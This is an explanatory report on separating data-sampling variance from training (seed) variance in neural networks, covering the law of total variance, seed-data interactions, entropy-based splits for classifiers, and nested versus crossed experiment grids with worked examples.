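# Separating data uncertainty from training uncertainty in neural networks with deep ensembles and snapshot ensembles

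## Why do two training runs give different predictions?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which training sets using examples. Training the same network twice usually produces two slightly different functions, which give different predictions for the same input. Some of the difference can come from the examples, since a different sample of patients, houses or galaxies would have led to a different fit. The training procedure also contributes because it draws random numbers at several points, so even two runs on identical data tend to produce different functions. Separating the two contributions usually requires training many networks and comparing their predictions.

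### One small network, from data to prediction

The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) works through a small regression network, which predicts a quantity rather than a category. The network takes one number as input and returns one number, with 20 hidden units in between. Each unit multiplies the input by a weight, adds a constant and applies a fixed nonlinear function. The output is a weighted sum of the 20 results plus one more constant. The network therefore has 61 adjustable numbers, all called "weights" here for simplicity.

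The training set is a list of inputs, each paired with its measured outcome. The loss measures how far the network's predictions are from those outcomes, here as the average squared difference. Training starts from random weights. It then repeatedly computes the predictions and the loss, works out how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Each weight w becomes w − η · ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. The textbook uses η = 0.03. One pass through the training set is an epoch, and this network trains for 100,000 epochs, finishing with a loss of 0.0105 on the training points and 0.0093 on separate test points. To make a prediction, the trained network computes its output for a new input.

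The textbook's network uses every training point at every step. *A Machine Learning Tutorial for Operational Meteorology, Part II* (2022) explains that this takes too much computation with thousands or millions of examples, so most people use stochastic gradient descent: they shuffle the training set, split it into small groups (mini-batches) and take one step per group. *PRAISE* (2026), a guide for scientists who do not program, describes the same loop, with an epoch ending once every batch has been used. Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026) point out in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* that the core ideas of such small networks carry over to current frontier models.

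The random numbers come from a generator that turns one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed gives the same sequence, and so the same starting weights and shuffles.

### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose first that someone collects a new training set from the same source but keeps the seed and all settings the same. The new points have different inputs and measurement errors, so different weights minimize the loss and the fitted curve changes. This would happen to a straight-line fit too. Researchers can rarely collect their data again, so they often imitate doing so with the bootstrap, which draws examples from the existing set with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) did this on five tasks, from image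 classification to predicting which peptides bind to an immune-system molecule, and ran 200 seeds for each source of variation while holding the other sources fixed.

Even with the same training data, a network's predictions can change if training starts from different weights. The network's loss has many low regions, and the initial weights help determine which one training reaches. They would make no difference for a linear model with a suitable learning rate, because its loss has a single lowest level and training gets there from any start. For networks, *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats the finished weights as a random variable, even for one fixed training set.

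Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured how much training runs differ on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a 14-layer network 100 times, changing only the initial weights. Accuracy stayed close to 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points, but on average two of these networks gave different answers on 10.7% of the test images. When they changed only the data order, the standard deviation was 0.25 points and the average disagreement was 10.6%.

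Language models show much the same pattern. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the final loss of a model with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and their variances added, changing both should have given about 0.0105. Each figure rests on only five runs, so the comparison is rough, but Bouthillier and colleagues also warn that the variances from separate sources do not sum to the total.

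Summers and Dinneen attribute the similar effects of such different changes to the instability of training. They changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows and left everything else identical. After three epochs, one network was 41% accurate and the other 31%. Both finished near 90%, but as different networks. When they repeated the experiment with other weights, the final networks varied about as much as with any other source of variation. On this account, any change to the weights, however small, causes at least that much variation.

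*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found the same sensitivity, mainly early in training, with all other randomness removed. The researchers copied a partly trained network, slightly changed one copy, and trained both on identical batches. Changing a single weight near the start sent the copies into separate low-loss regions, but the same change later did not. Summers and Dinneen, by contrast, still saw nearly the full spread across runs when randomness began only after 50 of 500 epochs. The results probably differ because Summers and Dinneen kept the randomness on until training ended, whereas Kwok and colleagues changed the network only once.

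Training runs can produce networks that are about equally accurate overall but give different predictions for individual inputs. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained one CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times and found that seeds that scored well on half of the test images did almost no better than average on the other half. The variance in true accuracy was about a twentieth of the variance in test accuracy. However, one photograph was classified correctly in 36% of the runs and another in 61%, so the predictions for those images depended heavily on the seed.

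### Other random choices, and what a seed fixes

Training nearly any network involves two random choices, the initial weights and the order of the data. Many training programs add dropout, which switches off a random subset of units at each step to prevent overfitting, and data augmentation, which flips or crops the training images at random. Some losses are also random. Diffusion image generators, for example, add new noise at every training step, and Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) found in *The FID Lottery* that this noise moved their image-quality score more than the initial weights or the data order did.

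A seed can fix all of these, but two runs with the same seed can still differ because graphics processors add up many numbers in parallel. The order of the additions can vary, and rounding then makes the totals differ very slightly.

| Random choice | What varies between runs | Does a seed fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Where training starts | Yes |
| Data order | Which examples share a mini-batch, and when | Yes, if the seed reaches the shuffling code |
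| Dropout | Which units are off at each step | Yes |
| Augmentation | The random flips and crops | Yes |
| Noise in the loss | The noise at each training step | Yes |
| Parallel arithmetic | Rounding errors | No |

*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) describes training runs with every random choice held constant. Their predictions still differed on graphics processors and similar chips but matched exactly on an ordinary processor. In a separate study, Summers and Dinneen could only switch this hardware effect on or off, and switching it off slowed the operations by roughly 15%.

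The size of the rounding effect is less certain. In Summers and Dinneen's image classifier, rounding produced as much disagreement as a new set of initial weights. Dufour and colleagues retrained an image generator 24 times with identical seeds and got weights that differed by 5–6% of their overall size. But the quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.047, against 0.438 when all the seeds changed. The architecture, task and score all differ between the two experiments, so each result may be right for its own case.

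The spread across seeds can leave out part of the training randomness, because the seed may not control every random step. In some experiments in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), the seed sets only the initial weights and the data order never changes, which is a common practice. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed set the initial weights and dropout but not the shuffling, because of how the code passed it on. A handful of seeds can also miss rare bad runs. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) ran 186 experiments with 100 seeds each and often found skewed or long-tailed results, especially in time series forecasting.

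### Fitting the same curve many times

*Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) uses a curve with a single input that helps to define "error" and "variation", which we have so far used loosely. The true curve is sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)), for x between 0 and 1. It swings up and down seven or eight times to the left of about x = 0.4 and slopes gently to the right. The measurements scatter around it with a standard deviation of x², so they are almost exact near x = 0, but near x = 1 the noise is as large as the swings.

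Suppose a researcher measures some points from this curve and trains ten networks on them, each with a different seed. On a transparent sheet, she draws the ten fitted curves as thin lines and their average as a thick line. She then repeats the process with a fresh set of points for each new sheet until she has a stack.

At any one value of x, the thin lines on a sheet differ only because of the seeds. Their variance around the thick line, averaged over all the sheets, is the *training variance*. The thick lines also differ from sheet to sheet, and their variance is the *data-sampling variance*, which is how much the prediction, averaged over training randomness, changes with a new training set. (Strictly, each thick line should average over infinitely many seeds, because an average of ten still contains some training randomness.) If the average of all the thick lines still misses the true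 curve, the gap is *bias*, a systematic error common to all the runs. The deviation of the measured points from the true curve is *label noise*.

Bias is easy to overlook because networks can make similar predictions that are all wrong. When Jiménez and colleagues trained several networks on one sample of this curve, the networks' predictions on the left differed little from each other but missed the curve's true shape. Each network also estimated how noisy the measurements were, and on the left these estimates were far too high because they included the networks' own systematic error.

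Unlike the other sources of variation, label noise remains however much data is collected. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of measuring a table with a ruler. The readings vary a little each time, and the hundredth is as noisy as the first. Label noise also affects the fit, because each new training set contains different errors that change the fitted curve. This effect counts towards data-sampling variance, and a larger training set reduces it.

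### Two meanings of "data uncertainty"

The literature uses "data uncertainty" for two different things. Valdenegro-Toro uses it, as do Gawlikowski and colleagues, to mean noise and ambiguity in the data themselves, technically called *aleatoric* uncertainty, which more examples cannot reduce. Jiménez and colleagues use it to mean the variation that comes from drawing one training set rather than another, which more examples do reduce. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2023) calls this second idea "data variability" and the part due to training "procedural variability".

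A reader who confuses the two meanings will draw the wrong conclusion about whether to collect more data. From here on, this report uses "label noise" and "data-sampling variance" instead of the ambiguous phrase, and "training variance" for what others call procedural or optimisation variance. *Epistemic* uncertainty is uncertainty about the true relationship that more data, a better model or better training could reduce, so it includes data-sampling variance, training variance and bias. Usage varies, and Coakley and Gundersen are willing to call run-to-run variation aleatoric because random effects cause it.

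### Different causes, different remedies

The usual way to reduce training variance is to use a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks with the same architecture, trained independently on the same data from different seeds. A snapshot ensemble takes less compute to train because it uses weights saved at several points in a single run, during which the learning rate repeatedly falls to near zero and jumps back up.

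Huang and colleagues show that averaging m independently trained networks divides the training variance by m but leaves the data-sampling variance unchanged. All the networks are trained on the same examples, so anything unrepresentative about those examples affects them all. More data shrinks the data-sampling variance, but random initial weights can still make two runs differ, however large the training set is.

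Suppose that for some input, the variance from the data and the variance from training both equal 4. A single network then has a total variance of 8. An ensemble of ten networks reduces this to 4.4, and an ensemble of a hundred reduces it to 4.04 but takes ten times as much compute to train. More runs on the same data cannot bring the variance below 4, so someone who needs a variance of 2 would do better to spend the money on collecting more examples.

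## How is the variance divided into a data part and a training part?

For a fixed architecture and fixed settings, a network's prediction at one input x depends on the training set S and the random choices O made during training, so it can be written h(S, O). *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (Neal, Mittal and colleagues, 2018) splits the variance of h into two parts using the law of total variance.

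### The law of total variance

Let m(S) be the average of h over all the random choices that training on S could make. In the earlier picture of curves on transparent sheets, this is the height of the thick line at x. Let μ be the average of m(S) over all training sets. The distance of any single prediction from μ then has two pieces:

h(S, O) − μ = [h(S, O) − m(S)] + [m(S) − μ]

The variance of h is the average square of this distance. Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each bracket plus twice their product. For any one training set, the second bracket is a constant and the first averages to zero, because m(S) is the average of h on that set. The product therefore averages to zero, which leaves the two squares:

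Var(h) = E_S[Var_O(h | S)] + Var_S(E_O[h | S])

Here E is an average, Var is a variance, the subscript marks what varies, and "| S" means "for a given training set". The first term is the training variance, P, and the second is the data-sampling variance, D. Neal and colleagues define D as the variance, over training sets, of an ensemble of infinitely many networks that differ only in their training randomness. They call P "variance due to optimization" and D "variance due to sampling", and note that the two sources can be separated in other ways.

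The expected squared error against a new measurement is the sum of D, P and two terms outside this split, the label noise and the squared bias. Jiménez and colleagues divide the bias into the error of the best function the network could represent and the systematic error from limited data and regularization, which restrains the fit.

### What remains after averaging several networks

Huang and colleagues' result about averaging, which the last section used, follows from the same identity. Suppose M networks train independently on the same S. Their average prediction still centres on m(S), but its variance around m(S) is M times smaller. Putting this average into the law of total variance in place of h gives

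Var(average of M networks) = D + P/M

With a data part of D = 1 and a training part of P = 4, a single network has a variance of 5, an ensemble of five has 1 + 4/5 = 1.8, and an infinite ensemble has 1. The data part is 20% of the variance for the single network and 56% for the ensemble of five. Which part is larger therefore depends on how many networks contribute to the prediction, and a claim about it is incomplete without that number.

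Geurts published a version of this result in 2002, before deep ensembles existed. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014), on ensembles of randomized decision trees, shows that his version is equivalent to a formula based on correlation. The ratio D/(D + P), here 0.2, is the correlation between the predictions of two models trained on the same data with different random choices. The closer it is to 1, the less averaging helps.

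### Reversing the order

The derivation above fixed the training set and varied the seed. If the seed is drawn independently of the data, it is equally valid to fix the seed and vary the training set:

Var(h) = E_O[Var_S(h | O)] + Var_O(E_S[h | O])

Now the first term looks like the data part and the second like the training part. They need not match D and P. Suppose that there are only two possible training sets and two possible seeds, all equally likely, and compare two cases:

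| | Consistent seeds: seed 1 | Consistent seeds: seed 2 | Inconsistent seeds: seed 1 | Inconsistent seeds: seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set A | 13 | 9 | 13 | 9 |
| Training set B | 11 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

The two cases differ only in that the two predictions on training set B are swapped. In both cases the averages for the two training sets are 11 and 9, so D = 1, and the predictions on each set lie 2 above and 2 below its average, so P = 4. Fixing the seed first gives the same answer when the seeds are consistent: 1 for the data and 4 for training. When they are inconsistent, both seeds average 10, so fixing the seed first gives 5 for the data and 0 for training, even though the first calculation gave 4 of that 5 to training.

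The cause is an interaction. In the inconsistent case, seed 1 raises the prediction by 2 on training set A and lowers it by 2 on training set B, so it has no effect that belongs to the seed alone. A symmetric split gives this behaviour its own term:

h(S, O) = μ + a(S) + b(O) + c(S, O)

Here a(S) is how far the average for one training set lies from μ, b(O) is how far the average for one seed lies from μ, and c(S, O) is the remainder. The total variance is the sum of their variances, called the data effect V_S, the seed effect V_O and the interaction V_SO. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, prove that this is the only split that does not depend on the order in which the sources are considered and stays consistent when one of them is averaged out. Lin and Dobriban (2020), in *What Causes the Test Error?*, reach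 the same split through classical analysis of variance.

In these terms, the law of total variance as Neal and colleagues write it gives

D = V_S and P = V_O + V_SO

so the interaction counts as training variance. The reverse order would count it as data variance. This report keeps Neal and colleagues' order, which suits anyone who has one training set and can only retrain on it. As Lin and Dobriban point out, a large enough ensemble on fixed data removes both the seed effect and the interaction, and leaves V_S.

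Interactions can also explain why the variances measured by changing one source at a time do not add up to the total, as Bouthillier and colleagues found. With inconsistent seeds, changing the data under seed 1 gives predictions of 13 and 7, with a variance of 9. Changing the seed on training set A gives 13 and 9, with a variance of 4. These variances sum to 13, but the total variance is 5.

The distinction has practical consequences once someone has several training sets. Adlam and Pennington consider networks trained on k_S independent training sets, with the same k_O seeds on each. The average of all their predictions has variance

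V_S/k_S + V_O/k_O + V_SO/(k_S · k_O)

Suppose we can train 16 networks, using more training sets and seeds with the same variances as in the table. Sixteen seeds on one training set leave a variance of 1.25, whether the seeds are consistent or inconsistent. Sixteen training sets with one shared seed leave 0.31 if the seeds are inconsistent but 4.06 if they are consistent, because the shared seed then shifts every network the same way. Using a different seed for each training set leaves 0.31 in either case.

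### Where the interaction comes from

The interaction can also account for most of the variance in large models. In double descent, test error peaks when a model is just large enough to fit its training data exactly, and falls again as the model grows further. Adlam and Pennington studied this in a network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights while training fits only the output layer, which allows an exact analysis for very large models and datasets. At the peak, the variance grows without limit as regularization approaches zero. A split that fixes either the data or the initial weights first attributes this growth to the other. In the symmetric split, V_S and V_O stay finite and only the interaction diverges, so averaging over either source removes the divergence.

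Lin and Dobriban found similar results in a related model, and also separated the training inputs from the label noise. The variance can be divided among the three sources (training inputs, label noise and initial weights) in six different orders. With identical settings, the training inputs dominated the variance in one order and the initial weights in another, because the large interaction between them was counted under a different source in each. Label noise contributed to the variance in this model only in combination with the other sources.

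These models do not train their first layer, so the size of their interactions may not carry over to ordinary networks. Huang and colleagues give a formula for a different simplified case: a network so wide that it behaves almost linearly in its weights, trained to convergence on the whole training set at once. If f₀ is the function that the network computes before training, its final prediction is

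f₀(x) + w(x) · (y − f₀(X))

where X and y are the training inputs and outcomes, and the weights w(x) depend on x, X and the amount of regularization. Suppose that f₀ averages zero over seeds. Averaging the prediction over seeds then leaves w(x) · y, which depends only on the data and supplies D. The remainder is f₀(x) − w(x) · f₀(X), the initial function minus the part of it that training removes. It depends on both the initial weights and the positions of the training inputs, so it can contain an interaction as well as a seed effect. The outcomes y do not appear in it, so in this idealized case noisy training labels increase D and leave P alone.

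Using only one training set also distorts the apparent bias. *Understanding the bias-variance tradeoff of Bregman divergences* (Adlam, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) shows that calculating from a single set underestimates the total variance and overestimates the bias, on average by the same amount. For squared error, this amount is D. Suppose the true value in the table above is 10, so there is no bias. A researcher with only training set A would see predictions that average 11 and record a variance of 4 and a squared bias of 1. Using more seeds would make the estimate of 11 more precise, but the researcher still couldn't tell that the error came from the sample.

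### Splitting the uncertainty of a classifier

A classifier predicts a probability for each class. Neal and colleagues apply the variance split to these probabilities directly, adding up the variances for all the classes. Another common approach uses entropy, which measures how uncertain a set of probabilities is:

H(p) = −Σ p_k log p_k

where p_k is the probability of class k. Entropy is zero when one class has probability 1, and largest when all classes are equally likely.

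One measure of disagreement between networks is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. If one network gives a photograph a 0.9 probability of showing a cat and another gives it 0.1, their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.693 (using natural logarithms). Each network's prediction has an entropy of 0.325, so the difference is 0.368. If both networks had predicted 0.5, the average would be the same but the difference would be zero. In Bayesian statistics, where the weights have a probability distribution, this difference is the mutual information between the outcome and the weights, a popular measure of epistemic uncertainty.

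Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, divide the gap between data and training. They write p(S, O) for the probabilities from one run, where S is now a bootstrapped training set. Let p̄(S) be their average over seeds, and p̿ the average of p̄(S) over training sets. The total gap is H(p̿) − E[H(p(S, O))]. Adding and subtracting the average entropy of p̄(S) gives two terms:

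- **Resampling:** H(p̿) − E_S[H(p̄(S))]
- **Seeds:** E_S[H(p̄(S)) − E_O[H(p(S, O))]]

The resampling term, like D, measures how seed-averaged predictions differ across training sets. The seeds term, like P, measures how runs on the same training set differ, averaged over the sets, so it also contains the interaction.

For small differences, the resemblance to variance is close. The curvature of the entropy function in the direction of p_k is −1/p_k. If the networks' probabilities stay near their average, a Taylor expansion approximates each network's entropy by the entropy at the average, a term proportional to the deviation, and a term proportional to its square. The linear term disappears on averaging, which leaves

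gap ≈ ½ Σ Var(p_k)/E(p_k)

Jain and Bates show that the remaining error depends on cubed deviations, so it shrinks faster than the variance as the networks agree more closely. For two classes, where p is the average probability of one of them, the formula reduces to Var(p₁)/(2p(1 − p)). The same disagreement therefore produces a larger gap when the networks are confident. A standard deviation of 0.02 gives a gap of about 0.0008 when the average probability is 0.5, and about five times that, 0.0042, when it is 0.95. For the cat photograph, where the disagreement is large, the approximation gives 0.32 instead of the exact 0.368.

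The split is exact even when the differences are large. Adlam and colleagues prove that the law of total variance holds for every Bregman divergence, a family of distance-like measures that includes squared difference and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between probability distributions. The entropy gap is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the individual predictions from their mean, so it splits the same way.

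The entropy gap is not the variance term in a classifier's expected loss. Neal and colleagues note that cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, does not split cleanly into bias and variance as squared error does. Adlam and colleagues, building on work by Pfau, describe a split that does work, but its central prediction comes from averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and rescaling. The entropy gap averages the probabilities themselves, which generally gives a different central prediction.

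### Predictions, entropy and test scores can give different shares

Researchers may split the variance of a prediction, its entropy gap, or the variance of a model's score on a whole test set. The three can give different answers for the same networks. Suppose that four networks, from two training sets and two seeds, give these probabilities to the correct class of two photographs, and that the score is the average of the two:

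| Training set | Seed | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| A | 2 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| B | 1 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| B | 2 | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.70 |

D is 0.0016 for photograph 1 and 0.0001 for photograph 2, and P is 0.0004 for both. Over both photographs, the data account for 68% of the variance in the predictions. With two classes, the resampling term is only 44% of the entropy gap, because entropy gives more weight to photograph 2, where the networks are confident and the seed matters more than the data. The data account for all of the variance in the score, because changing the seed moves the predictions for the two photographs by the same amount in opposite directions, and these changes cancel.

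In real test sets the cancellation is statistical. Jordan found that the errors of fully trained CIFAR-10 networks were almost independent from one image to another. For example, 21.83% of the runs got both of the unstable photographs described earlier right, and independence would predict 21.97%. If the errors on n test images are independent and a fraction ε_i of the runs gets image i wrong, the variance of the test error across seeds is

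(1/n²) Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i)

This formula predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points for the 10,000 test images, and the measured value was 0.149. A test set four times as large would roughly halve the standard deviation, although the individual predictions would be just as unstable. Changing the seed sometimes changes many predictions together. When Jordan fine-tuned the language model BERT on a small paraphrase task, the estimated standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller version of the model and 2.08 points for the larger one.

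The data part of the variance in test scores can also include variation from the choice of test examples, which is not part of D. Bouthillier and colleagues found that resampling the data changed test scores more than any other source, with initial weights generally contributing less than half as much variance. But they tested each network on the examples left out of its bootstrap sample, so every new training set came with a new test set. In their three classification tasks, the limited number of test examples was enough to account for most of the variation they attributed to the data. Their result therefore does not establish that a network's individual predictions depend more on its training set than on its seed.

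## How should the runs be arranged and the two parts calculated?

Estimating the data-sampling variance D and the training variance P takes a grid of training runs, with K training sets as the rows and J seeds as the columns:

1. Set aside the test inputs, along with any validation examples that decide when training stops. Every run uses the same ones, and no run trains on them.
2. Obtain K training sets of equal size, either new data or resampled versions of one dataset.
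3. Give each training set J seeds and train all K × J networks with the same settings.
4. Record each network's prediction for each test input, and split the variance separately for each input.

A nested design gives each training set its own J seeds, K × J in all, so the order of the runs within a row is arbitrary. A crossed design uses the same J seeds on every training set, so the runs in each column share a seed. Both designs need the same amount of training.

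A common seed has less in common than one might expect. The networks in a column start from the same weights, but the same shuffle puts different examples in the first mini-batch when the training sets differ. Yen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators*, therefore crossed the initial weights alone. They saved 15 sets of initial weights for each type of network and trained every one of them on each of 50 datasets. (Neural operators are networks that take a whole function as input and return another, often to approximate the solutions of physical equations.)

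### Correcting for a finite number of seeds

Averaging each row over its seeds and taking the variance of the K averages overstates D, because each average covers only J seeds and so still contains some training randomness. A row average is the prediction of an ensemble of J networks, so in a nested design its variance is D + P/J. If P is four times D and each row has five seeds, this estimate is 1.8 times D on average. Zhang and Chen (2026) prove the equivalent result for computer simulations in general in *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation*.

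The spread within the rows shows how much to subtract. Let B be the variance of the K row averages, dividing by K − 1, and let W be the average of the K within-row variances, each dividing by J − 1. For a nested design,

training variance = W

data-sampling variance = B − W/J

A crossed design needs a smaller correction, which uses the symmetric split into a data effect (V_S), a seed effect (V_O) and an interaction (V_SO). Every row uses the same seeds, so the seed effect shifts all the row averages by the same amount and adds nothing to B, the variance between them. The interaction does differ from row to row, so B exceeds V_S by V_SO/J on average.

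To estimate the interaction, take each prediction, subtract its row average and its column average, and add back the average of the whole grid. The interaction mean square I is the sum of the squares of these remainders, divided by (K − 1)(J − 1). With C as the variance of the J column averages,

data effect V_S = B − I/J

seed effect V_O = C − I/K

interaction V_SO = I

As before, D is V_S and P is V_O + V_SO.

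### A worked grid

Suppose that three training sets and four seeds give these predictions for one test input:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set A | 11 | 11 | 14 | 12 | 12 |
| Training set B | 12 | 16 | 17 | 15 | 15 |
| Training set C | 10 | 12 | 14 | 12 | 12 |
| Average | 11 | 13 | 15 | 13 | 13 |

The row averages are 12, 15 and 12, so B = 3. The variances within the rows are 2, 4.67 and 2.67, so W = 3.11.

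If the design was nested, "seed 1" was a different seed in each row, so the column headings have no meaning. The data part is 3 − 3.11/4 = 2.22.

If the design was crossed, each column is one seed, so the calculation also uses the columns. The remainders are zero except in the first two columns of rows A and B, where they are 1, −1, −1 and 1. Their squares sum to 4, and dividing by 2 × 3 gives I = 0.67. The row averages have a variance of 3, so the data part is 3 − 0.67/4 = 2.83. The column averages have a variance of 2.67, so the seed effect is 2.67 − 0.67/3 = 2.44.

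| Calculation | Data part | Training part | Data share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested, uncorrected | 3.00 | 3.11 | 49% |
| Nested, corrected | 2.22 | 3.11 | 42% |
| Crossed, corrected | 2.83 | 2.44 + 0.67 = 3.11 | 48% |

The training part is the same in both designs, but the data part differs by 0.61, which is the seed effect divided by the number of seeds (2.44/4). In a nested design, training set B might have a high average partly because its seeds happened to raise predictions, and the larger correction accounts for this. In a crossed design, all three training sets use the same seeds, so this cannot explain B's high average.

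The calculation has to match the way the seeds were assigned. Using the nested formula on a crossed grid is the worse mistake, because it subtracts too much and understates the data part by V_O/J on average. Using the crossed formula on a nested grid still gives the right data part on average, because the columns are arbitrary and I is therefore an estimate of P. The result is less precise, since I rests on fewer independent comparisons than W does (six instead of nine here).

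Covariances between columns also give the crossed estimate of D. Runs in different columns of the same row share their training set but not their seed, so the covariance between two columns, taken across the training sets, estimates D without any correction. Goda (2016), in *Computing the variance of a conditional expectation via non-nested Monte Carlo*, shows that this estimate is unbiased with only two runs per row. In the grid, the covariance between the columns for seeds 1 and 2 is 2, and the average over all six pairs of columns is 2.83, the same as the crossed estimate.

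The entropy gap for classifiers has the same problem with a finite number of seeds. Jain and Bates estimated it with plain averages, using 25 bootstrapped training sets with 25 seeds each for most tasks, and 10 of each for ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs. When the probabilities vary little, the gap is proportional to variance, so the same arithmetic applies. Even if resampling the data had no effect, using fresh seeds for each training set would make the resampling term about 4% of the seeds term with 25 seeds, and 10% with 10. A small measured ratio therefore needs this correction before it is interpreted.

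### What the interaction absorbs

With one run in each cell, the grid cannot separate a true interaction from randomness that the seed doesn't control. If rounding on the graphics processor or an unseeded shuffle changes each run independently, that variation stays in the residual after the row and column averages are subtracted. Yen and colleagues, for example, fixed the initial weights but not the rest of training, and they note that their residual contains both the interaction and the randomness of optimization.

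This doesn't change the split between D and P on average, because the interaction already counts as training variance, but it matters when checking whether a particular seed is good for every training set. Training some cells twice with the same data and seed makes it possible to separate the interaction from the uncontrolled part. Half the average squared difference between the two runs estimates the uncontrolled part, and subtracting that from I leaves the interaction itself.

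Yen and colleagues also calculated their shares more simply, by dividing each factor's sum of squares by the total. For the worked grid, this gives 24/52 = 46% each for the data and the seeds and 8% for the interaction, whereas the corrected variances give 48%, 41% and 11%. The bias is smaller with 50 datasets and 15 initializations, but about a fifteenth of the interaction still counts as a data effect. They measured each network's average error over a set of test functions, so their shares describe variation in overall accuracy and can differ from the shares for individual predictions.

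### Where the training sets come from

Drawing fresh training sets from the original source is the most direct method, but it usually requires a simulator. Jiménez and colleagues did this for an artificial curve, drawing 20 training sets and training ten networks on each. For real data, they split a record of 1.2 million New York taxi trips into 100 disjoint subsets of 12,067 trips and trained five networks on each. Disjoint subsets are independent of each other, like fresh draws. However, the result applies to a network trained on 12,067 trips, and the data part of the uncertainty should be much smaller for the full dataset.

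The other methods reuse one dataset of n examples. A bootstrap sample of size n includes about 63% of the original examples on average. Dirichlet reweighting keeps every example but multiplies its loss by a random weight. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates positive numbers with a fixed sum, here scaled to average 1. Jain and Bates chose this method because they expected a network to fit the data better if it trained on every example. Training on random subsets of m examples drawn without replacement is the easiest method to program, but the subsets overlap, so the networks' predictions may vary too little.

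| Method | What each network sees | Multiply the data part by |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh draws | n new examples | 1 |
| Disjoint parts | n/K examples, none shared | 1/K |
| Bootstrap with replacement | About 63% of the examples, some repeated | 1 |
| Dirichlet reweighting | All n examples, unequally weighted | 1 |
| Random subsets of m | m examples, many shared | m/(n − m) |

The last column converts each result into the data-sampling variance for a training set of n examples. It holds for estimators that respond smoothly to the data, meaning that a change in the weights of the examples changes the prediction by roughly the sum of many small, separate contributions:

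h(w) ≈ h(1) + (1/n) Σ (w_i − 1) ψ_i

Here w_i is the weight of example i, h(1) is the prediction with all weights equal to 1, and ψ_i is the influence of example i on the prediction. For such an estimator, the variance across fresh training sets is about σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the influences. If the random weights have mean 1, variance v and a fixed sum, the variance across reweighted versions of one dataset is about vσ²/n, so dividing it by v gives the variance across fresh training sets.

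In the bootstrap, w_i is the number of times that example i appears, and its variance is almost exactly 1. Dirichlet weights also have a variance of almost exactly 1, so neither method needs rescaling. For a subset, each example has weight n/m with probability m/n and weight 0 otherwise. The average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is (n/m)² × (m/n) = n/m, so

v = n/m − 1 = (n − m)/m

and the rescaling factor is 1/v = m/(n − m). For half subsets the factor is 1. For 80% subsets it is 4, because any two of them have most of their examples in common and their predictions differ by much less than those from independent datasets.

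The correction for a finite number of seeds has to come before multiplying by 4, which also multiplies any training randomness left in the row averages. The training part doesn't need the factor of 4. If the three rows of the worked grid were 80% subsets with fresh seeds, the data part would be 4 × 2.22 = 8.89 and its share would rise from 42% to 74%. Researchers who trained on 80% subsets without rescaling could easily conclude, wrongly, that the seed matters more than the data.

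### Why networks may not follow the rescaling rule

Neural networks are not always smooth in this sense. A network can memorize a rare example, so that leaving it out changes some predictions a lot, while halving the example's weight barely changes them. Removing examples can also bring a network closer to being just large enough to fit its training data, where the variance peaks. And a small change in the data can lead training to a different low-loss region, which adds variation that does not shrink in proportion to the change.

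Jain and Bates's results suggest that these concerns are real. Bootstrapping with replacement and Dirichlet reweighting should give the same answer for a smooth estimator with plenty of data. On CIFAR-10, however, the resampling term was 0.24 times the seeds term with the bootstrap and 0.11 times with Dirichlet reweighting. On a set of news articles, the ratios were 0.47 and 0.37. On photographs of skin lesions, where only a small network was trained on top of fixed features, they were closer, at 0.61 and 0.66. Jain and Bates attribute the larger differences to the examples that the ordinary bootstrap leaves out.

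Resampling can also change the training part. Examples given weights with a variance of 1 provide about as much information as n/2 equally weighted examples, and Jain and Bates's individual CIFAR-10 networks averaged 80% accuracy with Dirichlet weights and 83% without. How much the training part depends on the amount of data seems to vary with the network. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2021), an early draft of their 2023 paper, reports little dependence in its simulations. For a very wide network with 32 inputs, increasing the training set from 200 to 1,000 examples lowered the estimated data part from 0.0017 to 0.0004 but the training part only from 0.0035 to 0.0033. Jiménez and colleagues used narrower, deeper networks and found that the training part also fell as the training set grew.

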